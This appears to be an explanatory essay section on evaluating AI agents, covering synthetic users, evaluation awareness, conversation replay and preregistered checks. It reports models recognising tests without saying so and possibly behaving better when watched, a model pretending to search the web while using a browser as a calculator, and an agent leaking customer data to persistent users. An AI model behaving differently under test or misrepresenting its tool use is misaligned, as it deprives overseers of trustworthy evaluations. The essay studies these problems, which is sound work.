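### Selection error and validity error

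Suppose a bank preregisters every detail of a test of its customer-service agent. The synthetic users are polite, know their account numbers and explain what they want in one message. The bank runs 10,000 conversations, follows its plan exactly and reports a failure rate of 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. But 30% of the bank's real customers are confused, angry or misinformed, and the agent fails in 8% of its conversations with them. The failure rate in deployment is therefore 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8%, or 3.1%, which is well above the reported interval because that interval applies only to customers like the synthetic ones.

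The total error has two parts:

published rate − rate in use = (published rate − true rate in the planned simulation) + (true rate in the planned simulation − rate in use)

The first bracket contains chance error, which more runs reduce, and selection error, which registration reduces. Selection error is the bias that comes from choosing among simulations or analyses after seeing the results. The second bracket is validity error, which comes from simulating the wrong situation, and neither more runs nor registration affects it. With a million runs, the bank's interval would shrink to between 0.98% and 1.02%, but the estimate would still be 2.1 points too low.

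Registration can make a validity error more harmful if it leads readers to trust the number more. But if the bank publishes the synthetic users' instructions in its registration, outsiders can object before the test that few customers talk the way those instructions describe.

### Synthetic users compared with people

Zhou and colleagues, who found synthetic customers too cooperative, measured how far they differ from people. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and put 31 language models in the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100:

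| Score | What it compares between models and people |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Politeness, message length and similar features |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals in each message |
| Clarification | How often the customer sounds unsure or asks for information |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty |
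| Ratings | The customer's verdict on the agent afterwards |

The first four scores come from counting features of the messages. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, the similarity is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7 on the index, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

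The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. At that highest rate, the agent fails in 22.2% of conversations, compared with 36.4% with people, so a simulated test would miss about four in ten failures.

A synthetic user with a high index can still give an inaccurate success rate. Calibration error is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the synthetic user and with people. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than GPT-4o (73.5 against 71.2), but its calibration error is nearly twice as large (17.2 points against 9.6). A developer who wants to estimate a failure rate should choose the synthetic user by its calibration error, not by the whole index.

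Making a synthetic user more realistic is also hard. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on their findings and tested them on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

The scoring may be unrealistic too. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it scored as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement is expected because a customer can't see a wrong entry in the database.

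The people in the comparison were also acting. They were paid participants from a mostly English-speaking US population, following written instructions, with no money of their own at stake. The gap between synthetic users and real customers could therefore be larger than the comparison shows.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of synthetic user matters. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They then recruited participants in four countries, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant completed four tasks from a set of 18.

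| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American dialects is statistically significant, but the differences between countries are not. Among Americans over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 participants.

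Part of the calibration error is probably due to chance. The researchers ran each task five times with a synthetic user and picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five. They used these results as the synthetic success rates. But an agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. On the tasks with no successes, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants, and new runs with a synthetic user would probably have produced some successes too. This chance error can't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

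Conversations with synthetic users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with synthetic users and 24.5% of those with people. Human users were at fault more often than synthetic ones, for example because they misunderstood the task. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might fix the agent's mistakes but never learn that it handles users' mistakes badly.

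Synthetic users can also resemble people overall but differ in the details. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and then built a synthetic copy of each. The copies took about as many turns as the people did and matched them well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1 (F1 penalizes both missed and false purchases). But their sequences of actions soon diverged, and only about 2% of the copies chose the same product as their human counterpart. The F1 score may also be weak evidence of a match, since copies that always bought something would score 0.9 if 82% of the people had bought.

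None of the three studies measured harmful behaviour, so a safety researcher can't use them to predict the direction of the error. A synthetic stranger who politely gives up after the first refusal would make an agent look better at protecting private data than it is, while one instructed to keep pushing might make it look worse.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can cause a validity error even when the simulated users are realistic. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave better because it knows about the test, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

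The most direct measurement is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

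Asking models whether a conversation looks like real use has its own biases. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Wording also matters, since questions that bring out one model's awareness of testing may work poorly on another. The question also reveals that the conversation might be a test, so it measures what a model can recognise when prompted, not what it notices unprompted.

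Researchers can instead search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, which often gives a very different answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on replaying conversations, applied both measures to GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classified almost 100% of the transcripts from 15 sets of scheming tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8% of the scheming tests. Nearly all of those remarks came from one large set, and eight of the 15 sets had none.

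When a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the internal activity of six open models. Each model's activity contained a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the signal hardly predicted which answers would show awareness (the correlation stayed below 0.19).

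Models seem to have become more aware of being tested as they have improved. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. In another training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also called Claude Mythos 5's rate of awareness significant and said the model doesn't always verbalize it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

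Evaluators have started to limit their conclusions accordingly. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and says readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

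A fixed, published scenario may be especially easy to recognise as a test, since it can end up in a model's training data. Repetition may also make a test easier to recognise. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its Haiku 4.5 report. The set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. In a passage of the report quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it expects that the model often recognised them as tests without mentioning it in its output.

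Keeping the scenarios secret stops a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from two of OpenAI's private test sets as tests, about the same share as for public ones. It seemed to rely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The scenarios therefore also need to look like real work. To check this, a plan can include a recognition test, in which the tested model sees the study's transcripts mixed with real ones. If it can tell them apart nearly every time, the researchers should not present a low failure rate as a forecast of behaviour in deployment.

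### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's replay method uses real conversations instead of synthetic users. It cuts a conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. The user can't respond to the new reply, so the method tests one reply at a time.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies would typically be forecast at about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

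To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Any remaining difference from real use then had to come from the replay software and tools, not from a change in what users asked. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

The 92% success rate in predicting the direction of large changes deserves some caution because it represents 12 of 13 changes across three releases. Only four of the 13 come from GPT-5.4, the one release whose forecasts OpenAI fixed before seeing the outcomes. The results also did not support OpenAI's registered hypothesis that replay would beat the simplest forecast, which assumes each rate stays the same as for the previous model. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.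 It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simple forecast in eight of 11 categories.

Replay seems to reduce evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. When replay is used before a release, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that conversations still carried traces of the original model even after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages, so a new model might notice the mismatch.

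Agents are harder to replay because their tools change files and contact other services. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

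OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't obtain recent private conversations. They can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even the private data leave out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still need targeted tests for those.

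### Registering a check against reality

A plan can treat the simulated failure rate as a forecast and state how the developer will check it, how large an error is acceptable and what happens if the error is larger. Consider again the phone company whose agent must not disclose one customer's information to another. It expects a disclosure in 1% of conversations that offer an opportunity for one, and its limit is 2%. If it handles a million chats in the first month and one in 500 offers an opportunity, it will have about 2,000 real conversations to examine. The plan could specify:

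| Disclosures in 2,000 conversations | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 27 or fewer | The agent stays in use |
| 28 to 52 | The company restricts the agent's access to accounts and examines another 2,000 conversations |
| 53 or more | The company withdraws the agent |

The thresholds come from the 95% Wilson interval, which lies entirely below 2% with 27 disclosures and entirely above 2% with 53.

The simulation needs its own registered tolerance for forecast error. Without one, the company could call almost any result "broadly in line with expectations". The company might state that it won't approve the next version on the basis of this simulation alone if the observed rate is more than three times the forecast or less than a third of it. A factor of 1.5 would be too strict, because about half of OpenAI's forecasts would fail it.

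By the time this check is done, customers will already have suffered any harm. Releasing the agent to 1% of customers first would limit the damage, but it would produce only about 20 relevant conversations. Even if none contained a disclosure, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The company can learn more before release from a human validation sample. Zhou and colleagues recommend using synthetic users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Suppose 300 people each play one conversation, five for each of the company's 60 scenarios. At a disclosure rate of 1%, these conversations would produce only about three disclosures, far too few to check the rate. But the company could still use them to check behaviour that leads to disclosures.

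Suppose the agent discloses something in 0.5% of conversations when the user accepts its first refusal and in 3% when the user persists. If synthetic users persist 20% of the time, the overall rate is 1.0%. If people persist 35% of the time, it becomes 0.65 × 0.5% + 0.35 × 3%, or about 1.4%. A sample of 300 is large enough to detect that difference in persistence. The plan could require the company to make this correction whenever people and synthetic users differ by more than ten percentage points, and to base the release decision on the higher of the two rates. It should name in advance the behaviours to compare, so that the company can't look for a correction that lowers the rate.

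### Improving a registered simulation

One objection to registration is that it discourages improvement. A developer who discovers halfway through that its synthetic users are unrealistic may leave them as they are, because changing them would look like tampering. The test would then have little selection error but a large validity error.

The developer can instead register a new version and do a fresh run. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 came close to this. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later, they found two errors in the registered figures used for comparison and corrected them. They published the results of all three stages. For the hypothesis that replay beats forecasts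 based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the p-values were:

| Version | p-value |
|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 0.006 |
| April forecasts after corrections | 0.047 |

A reader who saw only the April result would be too confident. The researchers write that the final figure, although below 0.05, shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

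Allowing new versions also lets a developer lower its system's failure rate without making the test more realistic. It can find something unrealistic in almost any scenario the system fails and remove only those scenarios. People who haven't seen the results should therefore judge the realism of every scenario, including the ones the system passed. The new version should use fresh scenarios, and the old result should stay public.

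It also helps to run the old agent on the new version of the test. Suppose last year's agent failed 1.0% of the time on version 1 and this year's fails 2.4% of the time on version 2. If last year's agent also fails about 2.4% of the time on version 2, the test has become harder and this year's agent is probably no worse.

Developers who use human conversations to make a synthetic user more realistic should check the improvement on conversations that involve different people and tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, because the synthetic user may just be imitating the people in the first sample.
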